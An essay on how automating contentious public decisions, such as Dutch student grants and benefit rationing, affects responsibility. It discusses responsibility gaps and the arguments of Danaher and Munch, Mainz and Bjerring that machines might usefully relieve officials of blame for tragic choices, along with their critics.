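# Algorithms and responsibility for contentious public decisions

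## What it means to hand a public decision to an algorithm

Public bodies have used computers to settle individual cases since at least the 1960s. Tax offices, benefit agencies and traffic authorities were early users because they handle huge numbers of similar cases under written rules. An algorithm here is any procedure exact enough for a computer to carry out. It may be a formula that a clerk could work through on paper, or a statistical model whose rule is derived from past cases. Many of the decisions are contentious. Reasonable people disagree about them because they give some people what they deny to others, or trade one value against another. People therefore argue about who must answer for the results as well as how well the systems work.

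### One application, four arrangements

In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, the philosophers Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) base their discussion on the following case. A government passes a law that lets people with modest means apply for money, and it must choose whether officials or a computer system will judge the applications. Suppose one applicant is a freelance translator who earned less than the income limit in every month but one, when a client finally paid an old invoice. The law does not mention late payments.

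An official who decides alone reads the file, perhaps telephones the person concerned, and concludes that one late payment is weak evidence of her means. A colleague might conclude the opposite. Both are using discretion, which is an official's freedom to decide a case on its facts within the law.

Now the agency gives the official a score. A program compares the application with past ones and displays, say, a 70 per cent chance that the translator is ineligible. The official still makes and signs the decision, and on paper he has as much discretion as before. How much discretion he still exercises after seeing the score is an empirical question, and some of the best evidence comes from American bail courts.

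The agency may go further and make the algorithm's decision the default, so that a refusal goes out unless an official steps in. The power to replace an algorithm's result in an individual case is called an override. An official with an override starts from a result, rather than from the facts as an official with discretion would, and needs a reason and some spare time to change it.

Finally, the agency can remove the override. The algorithm's decision is then final, and the translator can complain only that somebody entered a wrong figure or that the rule itself is bad. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a system that comes close to this, Dutch speeding fines. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Since 1990, cameras and computers have produced a fixed fine for each level of speeding.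 A driver may still appeal to the prosecutor, but the law no longer permits a reduction on that ground.

### From caseworkers to the people who write the rules

In a 1980 book, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied "street-level bureaucrats", officials who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. He argued that their routines and shortcuts "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, a legislature may restrict a grant to people of "modest means", but the official who handles the applications decides what that phrase means in practice.

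The Dutch student grants office shows how automation changes the work of officials who decide individual cases. Its officials once knew most of their applicants, phoned some to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also decided that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's result. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had allocated grants. After that, a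 person looked at a case only if the student objected. Students later began to enter the data themselves, and the clerks' jobs started to disappear too. Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

By 2014, computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). They also decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that citizens filed each year. Civil servants handled the rest, such as files with signs of possible fraud.

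Somebody still had to define "income" and choose which other agency's database to rely on. Bovens and Zouridis regard the system designers and legal staff who make these choices as the successors of the street-level bureaucrats. The designers of the student grants system wrote their interpretation of the rules on travel expenses into the software, and the administrative court rejected it. When a designer misreads a rule, the mistake harms every student to whom the rule applies until someone notices, rather than only the students on one caseworker's list.

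Operational staff also keep some discretion. Zouridis and colleagues cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that staff in automated agencies still had room for interpretation, though it was less visible. Staff can still influence a result through how they enter the facts.

The change brought gains. Bovens and Zouridis write that an expert system "will not look out the window" to see who came by car, and they cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when such systems fully supported them. The student who received less because she could sew had good reason to prefer the computer, unless someone had programmed the sewing rule into it.

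All these Dutch systems apply rules that people wrote. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, call such systems hand-coded and distinguish them from four other types. Glass-box and black-box models learn from data, and differ in whether people can follow their reasoning. General-purpose systems include large language models, and agentic systems carry out sequences of steps on their own. The type matters to anyone who wants an explanation, since an auditor can read a hand-coded rule. But reading the rules may not be enough, because thousands of intersecting rules can be more than any person can follow, and even a simple rule can do unexpected harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of refusing a benefit after six months without work, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

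### What people mean by responsibility

If the agency wrongly refuses the translator, she may want several things from it, and the word "responsibility" covers all of them.

Answerability, which many writers call accountability, is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects and to those who oversee it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, take their definition of public answerability from Bovens. Under this definition, an actor must explain a decision to a forum, such as a tribunal or a parliamentary committee. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

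She may want someone to admit fault, which is a matter of culpability. Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong, and it traditionally depends on what a person intended, could foresee and could control. Or she may just want the money, which is a matter of liability. Liability is the duty to pay for or repair a harm, with or without blame, so the agency can owe her the arrears even if everyone in it behaved well.

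Responsibility can also be forward-looking, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility. In the translator's case, this means taking charge of the system before it refuses anyone, for instance by testing the income rule on people whose earnings fluctuate. The duty goes unmet when the people who build or run a system do not see it as theirs, or when they do but lack the training or nerve to resist pressure from above.

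People are often responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A minister, for example, may have to answer to parliament for an error she did not commit. Munch and colleagues add a distinction that becomes important once a dispute turns public, between being responsible for an outcome, being fit to be held responsible for it, and actually being held responsible. A junior official may be held responsible, and lose her job, over a refusal she had no power to alter.

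### The responsibility gap, and the view that there is none

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the machine's normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification.

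A machine that changes its own rules while in use breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had altered its own parameters after delivery. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can justly be blamed.

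The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich later set out three conditions for a responsibility gap, which Munch and colleagues adopt. The conditions are that an entity that can decide and act, but cannot be responsible, brings about an outcome, that nobody else is fully responsible for it, and that a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible. If a learned model refuses the translator, the third condition is easily met, since a caseworker who carelessly refused her would be responsible. The dispute is over whether someone else is fully responsible, most obviously whoever chose the model. People blame a drunk driver who has lost control of his car because he had control when he decided to drink, and they might likewise blame the government for the refusal because it chose the model. Munch and colleagues grant that the government is at least partly responsible, but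 leave open whether that closes the gap.

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), denies that autonomous systems create a gap in responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. Either responsibility traces back to human beings, who can be held to account, or it traces back to nobody, in which case the demand for a culprit was mistaken and there is no gap. The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes the milder claim that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Danaher accepts that gaps exist and would welcome some of them where a choice is tragic, meaning that every option leaves some moral claim unmet.

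Tigard's dilemma is persuasive about blame, since no one is to blame for harm that nobody could have prevented. It is much less persuasive about the other senses of responsibility. Even if everyone acted in good faith, the translator still has a claim to an explanation and to her arrears.

It is unclear how many government systems Matthias's argument covers. He observed that people can inspect and correct the rules of an expert system, and the code behind Dutch child benefit does not rewrite itself. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci nevertheless find responsibility gaps around systems that do not learn, and trace them to the older problem of many hands. Suppose that a ministry drafts the income rule, a contractor codes it, the tax office supplies the figures and a call centre takes the complaints. When someone questions a decision, staff in each place can truthfully reply that the decisive step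 happened somewhere else. This gap does not depend on unpredictable software, and a government could start to close it by deciding who must answer such questions.

### What public bodies want, and what they seldom say they want

Official documents focus mainly on efficiency. When Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025, its stated reason for using AI was to make the public service more efficient. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. Departments described what each tool could do and who had built it, but wrote far less about the judgement staff exercise when using it or how they handle results that may be wrong.

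In Britain, the pressure to adopt AI is financial. Under a 2025 national plan, the public sector was to "rapidly pilot and scale" AI products, while councils struggled to pay for the services they already ran. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and third-sector professionals between June and August 2025, with services for children with special educational needs as their main case. The interviewees named five challenges, including gaps in human accountability and council staff secretly pasting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT.

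Besides speed and savings, public bodies want consistency, impartiality and accuracy. The Dutch grants office became more consistent and impartial when its staff stopped judging students by their cars. The promise of greater accuracy applies especially to models that learn from past cases. All of these are respectable aims that an agency can state publicly.

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, look for scapegoats and pass difficult decisions to others. They will even give up discretion that could have earned them credit.

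In *Automatic Government*, Weaver (1988) examined indexation, the automatic adjustment of payments for inflation. The algorithm is very simple: it raises last year's payment in proportion to the rise in prices. By 1988, programmes that made up more than a third of the United States federal budget were indexed. Legislators who adopted indexation gave up the chance to vote for popular increases in social security. On the blame-avoidance account, they thought this worthwhile because they also avoided votes that would have made them enemies.

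Christopher Hood, whom Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) quote, divides the participants in contests over blame into "blame makers" and "blame takers". Officeholders dislike being blame takers because they have something to lose, including their positions. A formula is convenient to blame because it has nothing to lose.

It is hard to establish how often this motive drives automation. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat public decision-makers as agents of the public who sometimes serve themselves. They argue that decision-makers may cite trade secrecy, or the risk that applicants will game the system, to keep an algorithm opaque and avoid accountability for their own choices. They propose that lopsided error rates, or strong disparities between social groups, should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. Their argument is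 about incentives and includes no admissions from officials. Lyu and colleagues did talk to officials, but the challenges they report concern vendors, skills and missing standards, with no sign of a wish to avoid accountability. That proves little either way, since few people would volunteer such a motive to a researcher. Even indexation is ambiguous, because a legislature might adopt it so that pensioners can plan ahead. Conduct is better evidence, especially whether a public body kept anyone able to change a result, and what its leaders did when the results came under attack.

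### Hard to predict, or contentious

The official aims justify automation best where everyone agrees on what a good result would be. Matthias's lift is an example. It is hard to predict exactly how many people will want to go down from the 34th floor at ten past five, but nobody objects to shorter waits, so a better model is clearly an improvement.

Decisions about scarce resources can be the reverse. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare two rules that agencies commonly use. A hierarchical rule serves the top category first and moves down until the budget runs out. A weighted rule gives each category a fixed share. To apply their formulas to invented numbers, suppose an agency has 100 grants for 190 applicants, knows each applicant's situation perfectly, and sets the shares under the weighted rule at 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

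| Category of need | Applicants | Chance under the hierarchical rule | Chance under the weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60 | 100% | 40/60, or 67% |
| Serious | 80 | (100 − 60)/80, or 50% | 40/80, or 50% |
| Moderate | 50 | 0% | 20/50, or 40% |

The weighted rule leaves twenty people in severe need without a grant so that twenty people in moderate need can have one. Neither rule contains a forecast, and more accurate data would not show which is right. Moon and Guha also show that under the hierarchical rule the ratio between different groups' chances can grow without limit as the budget shrinks. Policymakers draw up the categories, so people can dispute those as well.

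Many decisions involve both uncertain predictions and disagreement about priorities. A model that estimates who will become chronically homeless may be wrong about a given person, and even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle whether the people at greatest risk should get help first. An agency that defends such a model by citing its accuracy addresses only the first problem, which is the easier one.

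### Absorbing responsibility or reallocating it

When a public body automates a contentious decision, it may be absorbing responsibility, which means handing the decision to an algorithm so that people no longer expect anyone to answer for the individual outcome. In the first case, the translator learns that the system has refused her, and the agency considers the matter closed. Or the public body may be reallocating responsibility, which means moving the duty to answer from one person or body to another, for example from the caseworker to those who write the rule. In the second case, the translator still has no caseworker to argue with, but a body she can identify must explain why the rule counts late payments, and can change the rule if the explanation is poor.

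The two arrangements look alike to a caseworker, who loses her discretion in both. The difference appears when someone disputes a result. Finding it means asking what the institution wanted from the algorithm, who could change the outcome, and who was accountable for it. The legal answer may differ from the one on the organisation chart, because statutes and courts have their own tests of who, if anyone, has made a decision.

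A public body can also move from one to the other without choosing to. In the early 1980s, officials in the Dutch grants office were formally responsible for assessments that they approved by pressing a button, but the system's designers had taken over much of the actual decision-making. Twenty years later, Bovens and Zouridis were still asking to whom the designers were accountable.

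## The argument for letting machines carry the burden of tragic choices

Most philosophers who write about responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes an outcome that nobody fully answers for, want to prevent or close them. Danaher argues that a gap can sometimes be a good thing because responsibility is a burden on whoever bears it, as do Munch, Mainz and Bjerring. If they are right, a public body that absorbs responsibility may benefit its officials. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), a survey of the debate, describes Danaher's position as less common than denying, avoiding or filling gaps.

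Neither argument is about a system in use. Danaher is writing about machines that can weigh competing considerations, often models that learn from data. Munch and colleagues count simple rule-based programs as AI, but they also assume that the government cannot foresee everything its system will do, which is seldom true of a simple formula.

### Why hard choices leave something behind

Danaher calls a choice tragic when it involves a conflict of obligations or values that no decision can reconcile. The unmet claim leaves what he calls a moral "taint" on the decision. One of his examples is a doctor who has the time and equipment to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50.

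Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas exist. They may appeal to the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The doctor was therefore never obliged to save both patients and has broken no duty. Others accept that the duties conflict but hold that one outweighs the other. They might count the quality-adjusted life years each treatment would bring, which are extra years of life weighted by health. If the 50-year-old would gain more of them, the doctor has a duty to treat that patient and, as on the first view, has nothing to regret.

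Danaher answers with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Suppose a man believes that he married on a Friday, then learns from a calendar that the date on his marriage certificate was a Saturday. His old belief disappears completely. But a desire can persist after he chooses against it. If he wants both a holiday in Aruba and a summer fellowship in New York, and chooses Aruba, he may enjoy the beach and still wonder about New York. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire. The doctor who saves one patient still feels an obligation to the other, and philosophers call this a moral remainder.

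Danaher draws on the philosopher Lisa Tessman for two reasons to think this feeling is justified, since having it does not prove that it is. Values such as freedom, equality and health have no common scale, so a gain in one does not cancel a loss in another. People are not interchangeable either, so a doctor cannot fulfil her duty to one patient by treating someone else. Both reasons apply to rationing by public bodies. When the agency with 100 grants used the weighted rule, the twenty grants that went to people in moderate need did not make up for refusing twenty people in severe need.

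Critics can dispute both reasons, but Danaher suggests it may be enough that people are unsure. An official who is uncertain whether severe need should always come first will keep wondering after she has decided. This fallback makes the premise easier to accept, but it changes the burden a machine would relieve. If the tragedy may be only apparent, the machine spares the official some worry, which raises the question of whether she ought to worry.

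### Denial, delegation and taking responsibility

Danaher thinks people cope with tragic choices in three ways, none of them ideal. One is to deny that the choice was tragic, which he calls illusionism. For instance, people who say they care about climate change take international flights and avoid thinking about the conflict. Denial spares people distress and stops them from agonising for so long that they help nobody. But it requires self-deception and tends to break down when the same conflict keeps coming up.

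In *Beyond Moral Regret*, Tuvida (2026) gives an example of illusionism from intensive care. Some ethicists call the dilemma of who gets the last hospital bed a fallacy, because triage rules exist to rank patients and no two patients are equally ill. Tuvida replies that triage rules pass the choice to doctors without removing it. Calling the dilemma a fallacy also implies that a doctor who feels regret after following the rules must have applied them badly, and it is cruel to tell her that if she applied them well.

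People may also ask someone else to decide. Danaher imagines two farmers who agree to divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair, so they take the dispute to an arbitrator. An arbitrator who only told them to divide the field fairly would be useless. Danaher draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that legal authorities serve people by doing this kind of moral reasoning for them. But delegation moves the burden to the person who decides. Facebook's content moderators judge offensive and traumatic material so that other users do not have to see it, and many have found the job very distressing. People who always delegate also get no practice in moral judgement.

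Finally, people can make the choice and live with the consequences. Danaher calls this responsibilisation, and he grants that it develops moral character and means facing the facts honestly. But he worries that others blame too quickly and overestimate how much control the decision-maker had. After a tragic choice, critics can always point to the claim that went unmet, so an official may face condemnation whatever she does. They may even blame someone in a "moral crumple zone", who had no real control over the system that failed.

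### What a machine changes

A machine can rank patients without feeling distress, so delegating to one could provide what the farmers got from the arbitrator without making an arbitrator suffer. Danaher assumes that today's machines feel no distress, and says his argument would not apply to a machine that did.

Letting machines make tragic choices relieves people of the burden only if they are not blamed for the results, and that condition is controversial. Suppose a hospital manager lets a machine allocate the last beds, and a patient who does not get one dies. If the family, the newspapers and the hospital board all blame the manager for choosing the machine, she carries much the same burden as if she had chosen between the patients herself. Because she can foresee this blame, she will also worry about the machine's choices as though they were her own.

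Danaher concludes that people can be relieved of the burden of tragic choices only if they accept the responsibility gap. They must agree that the machine cannot be responsible and that it would be wrong to trace responsibility back to a person. Most of the relief comes before anything goes wrong, when officials and the public accept that no person has a duty to make the choice, so there is no basis for blaming anyone later.

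His argument applies only to tragic choices, and only to machines that are reliable and actually weigh the competing claims. He does not say that every gap is welcome.

The law scholar Rebecca Crootof reviewed the paper for Jotwell in 2022 and suggested that such delegation might also help others, such as drone operators and reviewers of police body-camera footage. She had long argued for closing accountability gaps, and wrote that Danaher had made her position more nuanced but that she would probably keep arguing for closing them.

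Her examples, like the content moderators, are weaker support for Danaher than they seem. Much of the harm in these jobs comes from looking at terrible things. Using software to do this work would spare the workers that harm even if the company's executives remained fully answerable for every decision. A responsibility gap is needed only to relieve the distress of having chosen, and that distress is easier to find in a hospital that is short of beds.

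### An argument that needs no tragedy

Munch and colleagues stipulate that the officials and the computer in their example make the same number and kinds of errors, so applicants fare equally well under either. Most people would then prefer the officials, because a wronged applicant would at least have someone to hold responsible.

The three philosophers, however, suggest that the government has some reason to choose the machine if it is bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing. An applicant who is wrongly refused loses money whether an official or a machine refuses her, but when an official does it, a person also becomes responsible for a wrong.

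Following the philosopher Victor Tadros, they argue that it is bad in two ways. Part of the harm comes from consequences such as losing a job, losing friends or having a guilty conscience. These are bad for the official even if she deserves them. Society has reason to keep the penalties rather than abolish them, because they deter wrongdoing and express blame. It therefore also has reason to prevent the situations in which people incur them.

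Their bolder claim is that being responsible for a wrong is bad for a person apart from any consequences. They ask the reader to imagine a parent who hears from the hospital that her daughter Anna and another girl, Dora, have been badly hurt in a fight. One girl attacked and the other only defended herself, but nobody knows which was which. The parent will hope that Anna was not the attacker. This might be because an attacker faces punishment, so they suppose that the security footage is corrupt, that neither girl remembers the fight and that nobody will ever find out. The parent will still hope that Anna was not the attacker. In a final version, both girls die and only the parent ever sees the forensic evidence, which removes any worry about how Anna might behave in future. If the hope still makes sense, it cannot depend on consequences.

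Another example shows how this differs from Danaher's argument. Smith and Jones screen job applications and reject black applicants because of their race. Smith enjoys it and Jones does it out of habit. Neither faces a dilemma, because the right course is obvious, and neither feels any burden that a machine could lift. Munch and colleagues still think that replacing Smith and Jones would be good for the two of them as well as for the applicants, because a person's life goes worse for containing such wrongdoing.

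They conclude only that there is a pro tanto reason in favour of automation, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, and they say this is consistent with avoiding gaps in most real cases.

Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer may see no gain in sparing them. Munch and colleagues reply that people deserve to suffer only in proportion to what they did. An official who, through no fault of her own, relied on misleading information and refused a needy applicant deserves little suffering and may experience a lot. But it is doubtful that such an official did anything wrong. If she did not, the only harm left to spare her is unfair blame, which her superiors could prevent by not blaming her. The argument fits careless or prejudiced officials better, but an employer can usually retrain or dismiss them. The example of Smith and Jones gets much of its force from the stipulation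 that the company cannot replace them with other people.

Another objection is that automation also prevents officials from doing right. If wrongdoing makes a life worse, then correctly awarding a grant to someone in need presumably makes it better. Munch and colleagues answer that wrongs often weigh more. Suppose a correct decision is worth +10 to the person who makes it and a wrong one −10. A recruiter who judges two applicants correctly then scores 20, the same as one who judges three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice (30 − 10). Almost anyone would rather be the first recruiter, so equal weights must be mistaken.

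They then accept equal weights for the sake of argument, and suppose that officials decide correctly only four times in ten. The average value of a decision to the official is

(0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × −10) = −2.

The machine scores 0, since nobody is responsible for what it does, and 0 is better than −2.

Few offices are that bad, and the result of the same calculation depends heavily on the weights. If an official is right with probability *p*, gains *g* from a correct decision and loses *b* from a wrong one, the machine is better only when *pg* < (1 − *p*)*b*. For an official who is right nine times in ten, this means one wrong decision must outweigh nine correct ones. It is plausible that a racist rejection weighs that much, but much less plausible that a misread payslip does.

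Taking work away from people to protect their moral record is also somewhat paternalistic. Doctors replaced for this reason could reasonably feel insulted, and many people find purpose in making important decisions. Munch and colleagues concede that this may be a good reason not to automate. But they maintain that a government that automates anyway, perhaps for speed, gains an added benefit if fewer people become responsible for wrongs.

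### A wrong refusal and a tragic one

The freelance translator whose late invoice pushed her over the income limit may be the victim of an error. If the law entitles her to a grant and the agency refuses it, the agency has made a mistake that no competing claim required. Danaher's argument does not excuse such mistakes, and only Munch and colleagues offer a reason to prefer that a machine make them.

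Suppose instead that she is one of 80 people in serious need and the agency has 40 grants left. Even a flawless agency must now refuse people with good claims, which is the kind of choice Danaher means. The two situations can look the same from outside because she receives a letter of refusal in both. An agency has an obvious motive to describe its errors as hard choices. Danaher accepts that people may call a choice tragic to hide their own responsibility, and he wants open discussion of whether a choice really is tragic before anyone delegates it.

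Neither a caseworker nor a computer that applies a hierarchical rule chooses between severe and moderate need, because the people who wrote the rule already made that tragic choice. A hand-coded formula therefore cannot relieve people of the hardest part of the decision, which they must make before the program runs.

A learned model might take over more of the choice, because training sets its internal weights, but people still settle a good deal in advance. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Christine Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, explains that developers must choose cut-offs, decide which factors to ignore and define success. A bank's managers, for instance, make a choice about whose interests count if they want a lending model that avoids risky borrowers even when it also turns away many safe ones.

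### Why not draw lots?

A lottery can spare people a terrible choice without any artificial intelligence. Danaher takes this objection from Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky, who studied lotteries in the law. If three sailors share a life raft that will sink unless one of them goes overboard, drawing lots is quick, favours nobody and requires no one to judge whose life is worth most. Perry and Zarsky argue that institutions often have used chance, and often should, when the claims on each side are equally strong and time or resources are short.

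Danaher agrees, and notes that computers can run very large lotteries. But he thinks many decisions need reasons. A government that divides money between hospitals or medical technologies faces claims of different strengths and more facts than anyone can hold in mind. A random draw would ignore all of these claims and facts, whereas a machine could search the data for patterns and weigh the claims.

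Few people would accept a lottery for the grants among all 190 applicants, because it would give each the same 53 per cent chance, whether their need was severe or moderate. A lottery for the last 40 grants among the 80 people in serious need is much more attractive. Their claims are equal as far as the agency can tell, and by drawing lots it would acknowledge that.

Danaher's argument therefore applies to fewer cases than he suggests. When claims are equal, the agency can draw lots, a method everyone can understand. If some claims are stronger than others, the agency has reasons for its ranking, and an applicant can fairly ask what they are. The case for a machine is strongest when there are too many relevant reasons for people to weigh, but that is also when it is hardest to check that the machine has weighed them well.

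### Whether delegation sheds responsibility

According to Danaher, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that people lose any responsibility when they delegate to a machine. In an example Danaher adapts from him, a hospital's managers let a machine decide how much to spend on treatments for different illnesses. If something goes wrong, the manufacturer may share the responsibility, but Di Nucci thinks the managers keep theirs, because they would have been responsible for an allocation they made themselves, and they chose to resolve their dilemma by delegating.

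Danaher concedes that the managers are responsible for the decision to delegate, but denies that this makes them responsible for the result. The farmers' decision to use an arbitrator can be entirely reasonable even if the arbitrator's ruling is open to criticism, and the purpose of having an arbitrator is to separate that decision from the ruling. Danaher also argues that people who understand how tragic the choice was should be slow to blame anyone for delegating it. He thinks Di Nucci assumes too much, because it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for a tragic choice in the first place.

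The comparison with the arbitrator is less helpful than it looks. The farmers can leave the moral question to her because she can explain her ruling and because someone can remove her if she takes a bribe. Responsibility for the ruling then passes from them to her. When managers delegate to a machine, no one takes over their responsibility unless somebody else agrees to answer for the machine.

Danaher's claim that the blame was unfair all along is more persuasive, but it makes the machine look unnecessary. If people should not blame anyone for tragic choices, they could stop blaming human officials. Danaher answers that habits of blame run deep, and that machines could be the "disruptive force" that breaks them. He offers this as a possibility, and experiments would have to test whether people do blame officials less after a machine has decided.

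Part of this disagreement is an older one about what makes someone responsible. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), trace disputes about responsibility gaps to a division that the philosopher Peter Strawson opened in 1962. Strawson held that our practices of holding each other responsible settle who is responsible. If he was right, managers might stop being responsible for a machine's choices once society stopped blaming them. Most writers who believe in gaps think that facts such as control and knowledge settle who is responsible. On their view, agreeing not to blame the managers would change how others treat them but not what they are responsible for.

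Recent replies to Danaher mostly side with Di Nucci. Tuvida argues that a doctor who lets a system allocate the last bed is still responsible for the patient who dies, and has only hidden this from himself. He adds that if delegation becomes the standard response, responsibility shifts down the hierarchy, leaving junior staff with the blame and the regret. He also cites psychological research in which people forced into a choice by circumstances felt more regret, whatever the outcome. If that holds for officials who must send out a machine's refusals, delegation may not even bring them the relief Danaher expects.

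Others dispute that there is a responsibility gap to welcome. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, hold that the harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. Munch and colleagues could accept this and still argue that blameless harm is better than harm for which somebody is to blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), finds an abundance of responsibility, because many people can owe an answer for a harm without being at fault. This is a bigger problem for Danaher, because it suggests that an agency could spare its officials blame and still require someone to explain the harm.

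Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, takes a middle position. In one of his cases, a hospital applies an AI tool's recommendation about which of two patients to treat. Most healthcare providers would accept the recommendation, and the untreated patient suffers, though not terribly. Da Silva would have someone take responsibility to fill such a gap only if the harm is more than trivial and the gap was unavoidable or worth allowing. Someone must also be able to address the harm in a way that serves a purpose of responsibility, such as compensation or apology, and there must be a reason to call on that particular person. There must also be no other way to achieve the same purpose.

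This final condition is very important for public bodies because they often have an alternative. A no-fault fund can compensate the patient without singling anyone out, and Danaher also favours this kind of social insurance. A fund deals with liability and eases some of the pressure to find someone culpable. It does not provide answerability, because the patient can be paid without learning why the other person got the treatment.

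Gogoshin's *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024) is closer to Danaher's position. Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps arise but thinks that practices of blame were already flawed and often harmful, so AI threatens little that is worth protecting. Yet Gogoshin also concludes that the people and agendas behind AI matter more morally than whether it is opaque or hard to control. Someone can therefore be very sceptical about blame and still want to know who chose the system and what they wanted from it.

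### Visible trade-offs and fading skills

A computer may also make tragic choices harder to ignore. Human decision-makers can balance competing ideas of fairness without admitting which one they sacrificed, but a programmer has to specify the balance. Mathematicians have shown that some reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, so anyone who reads the specification will be able to see what was sacrificed. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues regard this as an advantage because it exposes discrimination that human judges could hide, but it makes algorithms less useful to anyone who hoped they would lighten the burden of these choices.

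Danaher concedes much of this, but replies that designers can also build systems that combine many considerations without revealing how they weigh them. He writes that explainability, like responsibility, is not always a virtue, and that such systems may sometimes be preferable for tragic choices.

This is the hardest part of his argument to apply to government. A private person may prefer not to know exactly how a hard choice came about, but a public body owes an explanation to the people it refuses, and it cannot give one if its system is designed to hide its priorities. The proposal also conflicts with Danaher's own safeguards. He wants people to delegate only when they are confident that the machine handles the moral trade-offs properly, and it is difficult to see how they could be confident if nobody can tell what the trade-offs are.

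The loss of moral skill is a slower problem. People who never make hard choices may become worse at making them, and Danaher fears that they would start to delegate ordinary choices too. He recommends a balance between delegating and deciding, and leaves the details to each society. Susienka goes further, and argues that people who outsource grave decisions diminish their own dignity because they give up capacities they need to take responsibility for their society. A public agency also needs staff who can notice when the machine's priorities are wrong, and it may have none if the office has not argued about priorities for ten years.

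### Is the burden part of the job?

Danaher and Munch and colleagues treat an official's burden mainly as a harm to the official. An older tradition in political philosophy treats it as something that people in power ought to carry. In a 1973 essay, the American political theorist Michael Walzer took up the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. He imagined a politician who has always opposed torture and must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel leader. The rebel probably knows where his group has hidden bombs that will explode in apartment buildings within a day. The politician gives the order because he thinks he must. Walzer argued that the politician may have done the right thing and still be guilty of a wrong. He should feel guilty, and the public should want a leader who does, because his guilt shows that he still recognises the rule he broke. Walzer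 would also have liked such leaders to be punished, though he saw that there is usually no authority to do it.

Williams, from whom Danaher took the idea of the moral remainder, drew a similar lesson for politics. In a 1978 essay he argued that only politicians who are reluctant to do disagreeable things when necessary are likely to refrain from doing them when unnecessary. The discomfort is useful because it makes people look for alternatives.

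In the grants example, 90 people go without because the budget covers 100. The choice between applicants may be tragic given that budget, but the budget is itself a decision. People in a life raft can't enlarge it in mid-ocean, but governments can often pay for more grants or hospital beds. A minister who has to face some of the 90 has a reason to look for more money. If a machine spares her that discomfort, she has less reason to do so.

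Susienka makes a related argument that focuses on the person affected by the decision. She thinks that judges, doctors and others with a duty of care must "bear the moral weight" of grave decisions. In her view, a patient whose insurer denies them life-saving treatment deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for them and tells them so. Withholding this, even when a machine reaches the correct answer, denies the patient recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for taking someone's standing as a person seriously. Susienka therefore supports a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, and thinks the public should decide which ones. Her argument is mainly about generative and predictive AI rather than older rule-based programs.

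A human decision does not guarantee that sort of respect. The Dutch official who stopped taking a student's need seriously after seeing him arrive by car was deciding in person. An official with hundreds of files may give each applicant no more thought than a computer would. The idea of dirty hands also fits routine administration awkwardly. Walzer's politician deliberately does something terrible to a particular man, whereas a grants office fails to help people it has no means to help.

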